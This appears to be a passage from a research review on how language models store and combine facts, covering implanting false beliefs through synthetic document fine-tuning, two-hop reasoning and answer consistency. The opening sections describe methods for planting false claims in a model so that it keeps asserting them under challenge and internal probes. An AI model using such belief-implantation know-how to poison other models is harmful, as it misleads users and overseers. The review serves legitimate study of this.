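One of the egregious claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 175°C). Slocum and colleagues tested how broadly the model applied this claim by giving it three tasks that don't mention it. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, which requires choosing a temperature. They asked about safety rules for commercial bakeries, where hotter ovens would call for different precautions. They also asked for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintenance, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out and therefore on how hot they run.

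Across the 24 claims, documents and prompting both led the model to use the claimed facts in all three kinds of task, although this worked less well for egregious claims in practical tasks such as coding. AlphaEdit mostly failed to do this. The table compares the methods on all three parts of belief depth.

| Method | Used in related tasks | Kept under challenge | Looks true to a standard probe |
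|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Mostly | Mostly, except egregious claims | Mostly, except the most egregious claims |
| Prompt | Mostly | Often abandoned | Mostly, except the most egregious claims |
| AlphaEdit | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because it was built to change simple associations, such as the capital of a country. A sentence about the margin of a vote in a particular state is harder to reduce to a subject and a new object. But trying many more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help.

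The scores for generality depend on how the researchers graded the answers. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, classified each answer as fitting the false account, fitting the true one, or ambiguous, and the researchers excluded the ambiguous answers. In the estimation tasks, an answer counted as ambiguous if it mentioned no distinguishing detail, such as an oven temperature. A high score on such a task therefore shows which temperature the tested model used when it mentioned one, but not how often it mentioned one. The questions about consequences, such as the bakery safety rules, were stricter, because an answer that left out the false claim generally counted as fitting the true account.

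A model can also mention a claim without using it to reach a conclusion. One of the subtle claims is that a fictitious Dr Elena Marconi discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. Slocum and colleagues asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The model trained on documents cited the discovery as a source of demand and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited it but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the edited model, which did not use the claim. One answer from each model is not enough to rank the methods, but the answers show why an estimate that mentions the claim may not depend on it. The judge had instructions to look for specific details from the false account, not for a changed total.

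Training on documents can make a model bring up a claim where it isn't relevant. A model that had learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when giving advice on writing a novel. Including web pages in the training mix reduced this tendency, as did starting each document with a marker that the model was not trained to predict. The final models still mentioned their implanted topics somewhat more often than the original model did, which may have raised their generality scores a little.

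### Who worked out the consequences?

Variety among the documents mattered most for generality. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed the number of different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirect tasks. Documents also worked better when they stated the claim clearly and agreed with the description. Looking realistic or citing respectable institutions mattered much less.

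The researchers conclude that varied documents make a model integrate the claim broadly with its existing knowledge. But varied documents also cover more consequences of the claim. A set of 40,000 texts about baking could include oven manuals, safety guides and equipment budgets that already assume 450°F. A model trained on one of these might answer the test question by recalling a connection made by the model that wrote the documents.

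The descriptions deliberately include implications, because a claim alone can leave its consequences open, as Hase and colleagues found with edits. For example, an inverse-cube law of gravity might or might not change the length of a year. A detailed description settles such questions, but it also gives the trained model some of the answers.

The experiment with paraphrases answers part of the objection. The paraphrases drew on the same description, including its implications, but produced much weaker results on indirect tasks. The implications in the description are therefore not enough to explain the model's success. The varied documents could still have added other implications, and Slocum and colleagues don't report separate scores for implications that appeared in the documents and those that did not.

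Some of the published examples are close to the training material. The description of the Fibonacci effect says that high-frequency trading firms use it in their algorithms. In one test, the model has to improve such an algorithm and is told that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels. It proposes adding the Fibonacci effect, a use the description already mentions. Another question, about whether a finance degree should include psychology courses, is further from the description, which doesn't discuss teaching. The model recommends the courses, but all the research it cites for the Fibonacci effect comes from the description.

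Tests in other languages give better evidence of integration. The model read about the claims only in English, but it gave the implanted answers as often when asked directly in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as it did in English. Edits to the weights usually don't carry over to other languages. This shows that the model can use a claim outside the form in which it learned it, although the questions were still about the claim itself rather than its consequences.

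*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found less spread. Training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's sentiment on directly related questions, but not its answers to loosely related ones or its behaviour in practical tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did affect a practical task. The document topics involve attitudes as well as facts, so the result is compatible with the findings on cakes and concrete. But training a model on documents about a subject doesn't guarantee that it will apply what it learns from them.

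### Claims that survive an argument

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked the models to criticise a text containing the false claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. One false claim was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022. After the warning, the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted and edited models correctly answered that voters had rejected it.

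Longer reasoning made little difference either. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and let it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering. The model changed its position on the claim while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

A well-integrated claim should be open to revision when it conflicts with other knowledge, so persistence is not always a sign of good integration. When the researchers pointed out facts about the world that contradicted a claim, the models often replied vaguely that the matter needed a nuanced understanding. They kept both the claim and the contradicting facts without reconciling them. Detailed evidence against the false claims from a simulated web search changed many answers, but similar evidence for them swayed the original model about as much. The models seem to follow authoritative text in their context whether it supports or contradicts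 a claim.

The researchers also added a warning to the top of each training document, stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, models easily picked out the warning and identified the documents as false. During training, they either did not make this connection or learned the claims in spite of it.

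The test of internal similarity used a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements, which usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. This happened with prompting as well as with documents, so passing the test does not mean that the model will keep asserting a claim when someone argues against it. A stricter probe, trained on examples that included true and false implanted claims, could identify most of the false ones, but not those about events after the end of the training data or three of the five about earlier events. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claims the probe identified, because the documents often presented their claims as surprising and the probe appears to have used traces of this.

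Claims that contradict basic knowledge were the least stable. After training on documents about the inverse-cube law, the model used it to solve physics problems, yet called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model could use either the new law or the old one, depending on the type of question. Training generally instilled a claim more firmly when the original model had assigned it a higher probability. That probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most of the tests.

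### Consequences of a fact in the prompt

Testing a model on claims it never saw in training documents would avoid the objection that the documents supplied the consequences. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) ran such a test in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, though for facts given in context. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact placed in a marked field of the prompt each time. They then put new facts in that field and asked about their consequences. For example, when the field stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, they asked the model how old the company was. It answered 28, taking the year to be 2023.

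An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of answers that counted as belief rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. On estimates and questions about consequences, the model came close to models that had each trained on documents about just the one fact being tested, except for events after their training data ended. It did less well in practical tasks and when challenged.

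The new facts were absent from training, so the model must have worked out many of these consequences itself. But it had the fact in its prompt, and models were already fairly good at drawing conclusions from a prompt. The training mainly changed whether the model accepted the fact and presented it as its own knowledge. In Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, belief rose to about 90% if answers citing the prompt were included, but stayed at or below 20% if they were not.

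Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's internal states into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared much more often after the original model read a false fact than after it read a true one, but almost never after the trained model read either. Training also made them less frequent for false statements outside the marked field, so the model may have become less sensitive to falsehood in general.

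The models that had each trained on documents about one false claim showed a similar side effect. When asked whether invented things such as the mineral "orrenite" or the "Ondari River" were real or fictional, the original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%, while the models trained on documents gave it an average of 34%. Training on documents about a false claim, like editing, can therefore change answers that have no logical connection to the claim.

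### Working out a fact that no document contains

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact from training examples that never state it. They chose five cities, including Paris, and gave each a meaningless name such as "City 50337". They trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city, which gave its distance or direction from known places. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. All the known places were at least 2,000 km from the city, so that no single example would reveal the answer. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures.

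The trained model could often identify City 50337 as Paris, name its country and say what people eat there, all without writing out any reasoning. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers compared these answers with the model's answers about the other unnamed cities. The model consistently beat this baseline.

In another task, GPT-3.5 saw only the inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed mathematical functions. It could then write definitions for some of them, such as x + 14, and also find which input gives a certain output. This is consistent with the reversal failure, because a model that has learned to add 14 can find the input by subtracting 14, without recalling a stored pair in reverse. No such rule connects a celebrity's name and film.

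These results are stronger evidence of integration than the cake estimates, because the training examples contained neither the conclusion nor its consequences. The model combined thousands of observations and connected the result to what it already knew. Training may have brought the internal representation of "City 50337" close to that of Paris, since this was the easiest way to predict the distances. What the model knew about French food would then have applied to City 50337 too. If so, the model joined a new name to a subject it already knew well, which is easier than revising that knowledge to fit a new fact.

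The ability was also unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions, and GPT-4 did better on the tasks that both models attempted.

### Why context is usually more flexible

In these experiments, training worked better than putting examples in the prompt. With up to 200 examples in context and no written reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities. Lampinen and colleagues had found the opposite for reversals. To locate a city, a model has to combine many noisy measurements, whereas to reverse a fact it only has to use one sentence in a new way. Treutlein and colleagues also chose tasks that would show what training could do and made no special effort to improve the prompting results.

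In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues suggest why language models can use information in context flexibly. The title comes from experiments by Blodgett and Tolman in the first half of the twentieth century, in which rats exploring a maze seemed to learn things that were not useful at the time but might be later. On the paper's account, what is learned gradually may stay tied to the task or format of the original experience, while a memory of the experience itself can be used for new purposes. A sentence in a language model's prompt is like such a memory, because all of it remains available for any later question.

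This account also suggests a remedy. Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences from facts in its prompt, then added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model generalised better on several of their datasets and on other benchmarks. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a model similarly reads a description in its prompt and writes thousands of texts that apply it. This method's advantage over editing may therefore come largely from inferences made in context by the model that wrote the texts.

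## Can a model combine two facts that it learned separately?

When one model writes training documents for another, the documents often already connect a claim to its consequences. *Two-hop questions*, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", test whether a model can make such a connection itself. Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, so the answer requires one fact from biography and one from chemistry. The number 86 is the *bridge entity*, which joins the two facts but doesn't appear in the question. Researchers usually require an immediate answer, because a model that first writes down "86" has split the problem into two ordinary questions.

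Even an immediate right answer does not prove that the model combined two facts. Take the question of who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*. The bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono, but a model could get there by several shortcuts:

- It may have memorised the whole answer from a text that says Ono married the singer of *Imagine*.
- It may guess a popular answer, and say "Yoko Ono" even when asked for the spouse of "the performer", with no song named.
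- It may associate the song with Ono, and complete even the senseless "The spouse of *Imagine* is" with her name.

A description can also be so common that it works like a name. "The 17th US president" is almost another name for Andrew Johnson, so answering when he was born takes little more than one fact. The Tesla question is harder to answer by a shortcut, because few texts mention both Tesla's age at death and radon.

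### The compositionality gap

A wrong answer is ambiguous too, because the model may not know one of the facts. In 2022, Press and colleagues therefore counted a two-fact question only if the model could answer a separate question about each fact. The *compositionality gap* is the share of these two-fact questions that the model still gets wrong. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that Press and colleagues found a significant gap in several models.

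Suppose a model gets 1,000 two-hop questions and knows both facts for 600 of them. The other 400 don't count. If it answers 240 of the 600 correctly and 360 incorrectly, then:

compositionality gap = 360 / 600 = 60%

Shortcuts make the gap look smaller than it is. If 100 of the 240 correct answers came from memory or guessing, the model failed to combine the facts in 460 of 600 cases, or 77%. This is a serious problem with real facts. According to Balesni and colleagues, Yang and colleagues found that memorised answers could explain most, though not all, of models' success on two-hop questions.

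Yang and colleagues also examined the two steps separately. According to the summary in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026), larger models showed clearer signs of having found the bridge but were hardly any better at the second step.

### A bridge that appears too late

A transformer processes text in a fixed sequence of layers. To answer a two-hop question in one pass, it has to find the bridge in one layer and then look up the second fact in a later one. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) investigated where this goes wrong. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from the database Wikidata and removed those that a model could answer by guessing or association. They compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions where it knew both facts but failed to combine them.

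To see what the model had worked out at each layer, researchers copied its internal state into a second prompt that made it describe what the state represented. At the last token of "the performer of *Imagine*", the description often named John Lennon, the bridge between the two facts. Across six models, this method found the bridge for 41–78% of the questions, mostly in early layers. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge first appeared around layer 8 on average, and the final answer around layer 17. The method often found the bridge even when the model answered incorrectly.

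Biran and colleagues suggest that by the time the model has found Lennon, it may have passed the layers that can retrieve his spouse.

They tested this by taking an internal state from a later layer and putting it back into an earlier one, so that the model could use the layers in between again. For up to 66% of the failed questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. That figure is an upper limit, because they tried many pairs of layers and needed only one to work. The evidence on timing is also mixed, since the bridge appeared later when the model failed in four of the six models but slightly earlier in the other two. The editing results from He and colleagues support the explanation, because an edit to the second fact worked better in later layers.

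### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues ruled out shortcuts by inventing the facts. They created 693 chains in which one person is married to another, who was born in some city. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the individual facts, each worded 30 ways. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included two-hop questions with answers, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243 chains.

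The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. But when they had to answer immediately where Russ's spouse was born, their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two models whose probabilities Balesni and colleagues could measure, the correct city was about as improbable as a city taken from another question.

They then tried to fix the failure in Llama 3 8B. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, so bad ordering alone should still leave accuracy near 50%. They forced the right order anyway, by training early layers on the first facts and later layers on the second. Accuracy stayed at chance. They also trained the model to represent the bridge internally, but this didn't carry over to new questions. So a bridge that appears too late can't be the whole explanation, at least for newly taught facts.

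The model did answer some questions when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated chains. When the facts shared a training document, the model may simply have learned to associate Russ with Showing because the two names occurred together.

In the most informative success, a model combined an invented fact with a natural one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and then asked who created her favourite language. No text connects this fictional person with Scala's real creator, so the model had no shortcut to the answer. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, averaged over 17 sets of such facts. It knew only about 65% of the natural facts, so it could hardly have scored much above 65%.

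Balesni and colleagues did not expect this result and do not explain it. They hypothesize that the failures occur because a model learns to *produce* "Hay" in one fact and to *start from* "Hay" in the other, and the internal state that works for the first task may not work for the second. Wang and Sun gave a similar explanation for the reversal failure.

### One hundred thousand invented people

The same failure occurs in models trained from scratch, where facts may be less isolated than fine-tuned ones. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) extended Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies of 100,000 invented people by giving each person a friend and an enemy. All the biographies stated single facts. The training text also included statements that combined two facts, but only for one group, the *exposed* people. Some of these statements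 named the bridge, as in "Zinedine's closest friend, Thierry, was born in May", and others left it out.

Karmim and colleagues fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about three quarters of the exposed people, then tested the models on questions about the other quarter and about the unexposed people. The table shows results for a small GPT-2 model. Some of the combined statements were subject-relation-object triplets instead of sentences.

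| Combined statements in training | Exposed: single facts | Exposed: pairs | Unexposed: single facts | Unexposed: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the bridge | 96% | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Sentences that omit the bridge | 83% | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Triplets that omit the bridge | 96% | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and triplets | 99% | 76% | 82% | 1% |

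The model in the fourth row had also lost many of the single facts about unexposed people, so it could not have combined them. But a Llama-style model trained the same way kept 99% of those facts and still answered only 1% of the questions about pairs, compared with 77% for exposed people.

The 76% is weaker evidence of combination than it seems. The training text already contained combined statements about the exposed people, so the model may have been recalling one of these to answer a new question. On three-hop questions, such as one about the birthday of a friend's enemy, its accuracy was only 1–2% for exposed and unexposed people alike, which supports this reading. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

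### Practice in second place

Experiments with abstract symbols show more exactly what kind of exposure matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small transformer on many single facts, but used only some of them in two-hop examples. They then tested it on pairs of facts that it had never seen together:

| First fact used in two-hop examples? | Second fact used in two-hop examples? | Result on new pairs |
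|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Partial success, later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The first row is real combination, because the pairs were new. The other rows show that the second fact is the obstacle.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by what the upper layers learn. When the model learns that the creator of Scala is Martin Odersky, its lower layers find "Odersky" as soon as the model has read the language and the relation, so the upper layers only have to turn this result into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find Scala, and the upper layers must look up its creator. They have never done this for a fact that the model saw only on its own. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues found that a simple linear formula reproduced what the upper layers do almost perfectly for single facts, but much less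 well for two-hop questions. Training the upper layers further on single facts, presented as internal states instead of words, greatly improved the results.

Venuto and Venuto obtained a similar improvement by changing only the training text. They repeated each individual fact with a meaningless placeholder, which moved the fact to the position of the second fact in a two-hop question. A small model had scored near zero on facts it had never seen in combination, but with this change it eventually answered all the questions about them correctly. The method required two-hop examples for some facts, and those facts also had to appear in the new format. Without any two-hop examples, the model did not learn to combine facts, even with an identity bridge like the one used against the reversal failure.

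These results qualify Karmim and colleagues' claim that a model must see an entity in combined contexts before it can combine facts about that entity. Venuto and Venuto's model combined facts without seeing such contexts, as long as its training included retrieving the fact from the right position. But the questions were strings of three symbols in a fixed order, and ordinary sentences have no fixed place for the second fact.

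A model can also lose this ability as training continues. In most of these experiments, the model learns to predict only the answer, whereas a language model has to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, designed a network that could combine facts about entities it had never seen as bridges. It got nearly all such questions right when trained to predict only answers, and stayed at that level. When it was trained to predict every token, its accuracy reached 78% on average and then declined because it got worse at the second step of combining the facts, although it could still recall both.

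Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found that the training data a small model needs grows exponentially with the number of facts it must chain together, while the number of layers it needs grows linearly.

### Natural facts in large models

Large models do much better on facts from ordinary training. A test from January 2026 used questions like the one about Tesla, which chain facts about ages at death, atomic numbers, prize winners and US states. Shortcuts were difficult because the facts in each chain were largely unrelated, always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and no description was so familiar that it worked as a name. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, so few of its errors can be due to missing knowledge. The table shows the results for three models that had to answer without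 written reasoning.

| Model | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini depend on *filler*, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after each question. Filler adds no information but gives the model more tokens over which to compute. Without it, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop and 18% on three-hop questions. Gemini's scores are also somewhat uncertain because users cannot switch off its reasoning. But the test counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong and allowed at most 20 tokens, so hidden reasoning is unlikely to account for much of the score.

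Gemini and Opus 4.5 could usually recall two numbers and add them, but they often failed when they had to use the sum to look up another fact. Gemini was right 89% of the time when asked to add two numbers it had to recall, such as a person's age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. When asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, it was right 36% of the time. Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 7%.

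OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further. In September 2026, Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written prompts, with no written reasoning. One group of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's airport bears the inventor's name, and the questions identify that city in increasingly indirect ways:

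| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Surnames have few letters, so a model might sometimes guess the element correctly. Subramani's test is small and informal, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

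Subramani suspects that the improvement comes from Astra's design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that Astra is a *looped* transformer, which runs its internal state through some of the same layers more than once. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited their use of the technique, and Raschka notes that the original report may have misdescribed it. If the report is right, looping would address the problem that Biran and colleagues described, because a bridge found in a late layer could return to the layers that hold the second fact. Zhang and colleagues' small model could combine all four kinds of pair once they looped it. But looping alone is not always enough. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, which had fewer two-hop examples for each fact, an ordinary looped model answered almost none of the questions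 about unfamiliar bridges.

### Does exposure explain both sets of results?

Exposure during training can explain much of the contrast between invented and natural facts. Ordinary text often refers to things by description, as in "the inventor's home country" or "the director's next film". Learning to predict such text gives a model practice at retrieving facts about well-known people and places that the text doesn't name. Invented facts that appear only as isolated statements give it no such practice.

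This would also account for the result that puzzled Balesni and colleagues. In all 17 of their mixed datasets, the invented fact came first and the natural fact second. That is the arrangement in which Zhang and colleagues' model had partial success, since only the second fact needs earlier practice. If the explanation is right, the opposite arrangement should fail. For example, a model that learns an invented fact about Martin Odersky should be unable to use it to answer a question about "the creator of Scala".

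The evidence from large models is less clear. When the January test used better-known facts, which have probably appeared in more contexts, Opus 4 improved from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 60% to 53%. Exposure also doesn't explain why filler helps, because filler doesn't change what the model has learned. More likely, exposure affects which facts a model can use as a second step, while the model's design and available computation limit how many steps it can take. Researchers cannot check this in commercial models, whose training data are secret, but they could teach two invented facts separately to a model as capable as Gemini 3 Pro or Astra and see whether it combines them.

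### Writing down the bridge

Written reasoning removes most of the difficulty. Balesni and colleagues' models performed at chance on questions about pairs of invented facts without it, but answered most of them correctly when they could reason step by step. On the natural facts in the January test, Opus 4.5 with reasoning answered 96.8% of all questions correctly, including those with four hops.

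Once a model has written "Russ is married to Hay", the name "Hay" enters at the first layer in the same form as in training, so the model can look up Hay's birthplace as a single fact. This avoids both the problem of late layers and the mismatch between producing a name and starting from it. For these invented facts, the model therefore recalls each fact separately from its weights and connects them through the name it has written.

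Having the facts in the prompt helps less if the model cannot write down the intermediate step. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, trained models with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens of general text and gave them seven short sentences. Three stated people's birth years, three said that someone else was born in the same year as one of these people, and the last asked for a birth year. Guessing one of the three years would be right a third of the time. The best models were right about half the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also included 500 tokens of unrelated text. The models did not need to recall any of these facts from their weights, so their errors came from difficulty following a link without writing it down.

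More capable models have this ability. When the prompt listed every fact and repeated the problem several times, Opus 4.5 answered all two-hop and three-hop questions and over 75% of four-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra scored 100% on n-hop lookup, with chains of up to ten links, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. The task's name suggests that its prompts also supply the links. On Subramani's questions, where Astra had to recall each link from its weights, its accuracy fell to 20% on a much shorter chain.

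## How much do answers vary with wording, language and context?

Asking a model for one fact several times, changing only the wording, the language or the surrounding text, is a simpler test than asking it to join two facts. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) defines *consistency* as the share of pairs of equivalent questions that get the same answer. With n wordings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

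Suppose a model answers five wordings of "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" and names Daphne Barrington four times and Tomas Verrill once. Its accuracy is 80%, but only six of the ten pairs match:

consistency = 6 / 10 = 60%

A stricter measure counts a fact only if the model gets it right under every wording, and would give 0% here. A consistency score does not measure whether answers are true, so a model that wrongly named Verrill all five times would score 100%.

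### Differences that the wording does not cause

Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so they can give two different answers to the same question. Suppose a model names Barrington 80% of the time under any wording, and otherwise gives a new wrong name each time. Two of its answers match with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the 60% above could be due to chance alone. Researchers can check for this by repeating the original question and comparing how often the answers differ between repeats with how often they differ between wordings. They can also avoid the problem by using only the model's most probable answer.

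A paraphrase may also change the question. "Who made *A Journey Through Time*?" could mean the director or the studio. Other questions have several right answers. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that answers Albania one time and Bulgaria another has not contradicted itself. Careful studies use only relations with a single answer and have people check the paraphrases.

Multiple-choice questions add further errors. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) examined six methods that researchers use to decide whether a model knows an answer. They applied the methods to six models with 1 to 70 billion weights, then made small changes to the questions without changing their meaning. The table shows how often three of the models kept the same answer on a test of academic subjects. The results are ranges across the six methods because, for each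 method, the researchers counted only the questions it classed as known both before and after the change.

| Change to the question | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces | 88–99% | 92–96% | 77–96% |
| Typing errors | 85–97% | 89–95% | 76–95% |
| Same options in a new order | 53–73% | 70–82% | 10–26% |

Picking at random from four options would give the same answer 25% of the time. OLMo's scores in the last row therefore suggest that it often chose options by their position in the list rather than their content, so the scores are weak evidence about the facts it had stored.

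The methods were also unreliable. In the worst case, two methods gave the same verdict on only 7% of the questions with the same model and prompts, largely because some methods classed far more answers as unknown than others did. The share of facts a model is said not to know can therefore depend heavily on how researchers measured it.

### Paraphrases from ParaRel to GPT-5

Elazar and colleagues built an early test of consistency called ParaRel. It contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "*Homeland* premiered on …" and "*Homeland* originally aired on …". Graduate students checked a sample of the paraphrases and accepted 95.5% of them. Elazar and colleagues tested BERT and other masked models from 2018 and 2019, measuring consistency only on the 31 relations with a single right answer. They took each model's top-ranked answer from a fixed list of candidates, so the answers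 did not vary by chance.

| Model | Right on the standard wording | Matching pairs | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |

Some of the inconsistency came from missing knowledge. When BERT-large did not get a fact right under any wording, 48.1% of its pairs of answers matched, compared with 65.2% when it got the fact right at least once. So about a third of the pairs disagreed even when the model could supply the fact under some wording. For example, BERT-large correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with "Amsterdam", but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with "Madagascar".

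Despite a mismatch like this, the model might have only one entry for Pauw's birthplace, which the second wording fails to reach. A further experiment gives this explanation some support. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base, a smaller version, to give matching predictions for paraphrases of three relations. On 25 other relations, its consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and its accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. The training included no facts about those relations, so the model probably became better at retrieving what it already had. But the effect was small, and ordinary training on the same sentences produced nearly half of it.

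Newer models still change their answers when the wording changes. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that cause other models to make mistakes. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. The researchers used only questions the tested model had first answered correctly. The table gives the results for PopQA, a set of factual questions, with the stronger of their two paraphrasing models.

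| Model | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38.1% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 17.6% |

These are close to worst-case figures, since the paraphrases came from a model rewarded for provoking errors. The last column is also very sensitive to chance. A model that answered correctly 90% of the time under every wording would still make at least one error in five tries on 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of questions. GPT-5's 17.6% is well below that, which suggests that its answers to most of these questions are very stable.

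### Harmless sentences and misleading company

Answers can also change when the question stays the same but the text around it does not. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a harmless sentence on the same topic before each question. One such sentence was "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career", followed by a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They tested 16 models on six benchmarks, and ten more models on one of these. For each question, they collected 30 answers with no added sentence and 30 with one. Their measure, C3 (cross-contextual consistency), compares the two sets as a whole:

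C3 = 1 − distance(answers without a sentence, answers with a sentence)

The distance runs from 0 to 1. A model that named Barrington 80% of the time in both conditions would score close to 1, even though its individual answers varied. The score therefore separates the effect of the context from random variation. Wu and colleagues also checked that the added sentences did not give away answers. On statistics questions, the 26 models answered about as many correctly with the added sentences as without them.

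The researchers then tested whether stable answers are more often correct. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, averaged over 16 models. A signal no better than chance would give 0.5. SimpleQA is a set of short, difficult factual questions.

| Signal | SimpleQA | Common sense | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 0.823 | 0.722 | 0.597 |
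| Agreement when the same question is repeated | 0.792 | 0.643 | 0.577 |
| Agreement across paraphrases | 0.773 | 0.634 | 0.547 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.490 | 0.542 | 0.496 |

On SimpleQA, repeating the question reveals almost as much instability as adding a sentence does, so most of the instability doesn't depend on context. A model's answers to questions it has learned poorly seem to vary under any conditions, which is a sign of weak knowledge rather than of separate entries for separate contexts. Wu and colleagues also found that the models gave stable but wrong answers to some questions, many of them about statistics.

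A stable right answer can be fragile in another way. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested whether it matters how well a model knows the facts *around* an answer. They collected 2,000 facts that do not change over time, and about eight neighbouring facts for each. If the answer to a question was Harvard University, for instance, a neighbouring question might ask where Harvard is. The neighbouring questions were yes/no or multiple-choice. Each fact got a score:

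score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for its m neighbours. Suppose a model always gets the main question right and gets three neighbours right 100%, 90% and 40% of the time. The score is (1 × 0.9 × 0.4)^(1/3) ≈ 0.71. If the model never gets one of the neighbours right, the score is 0.

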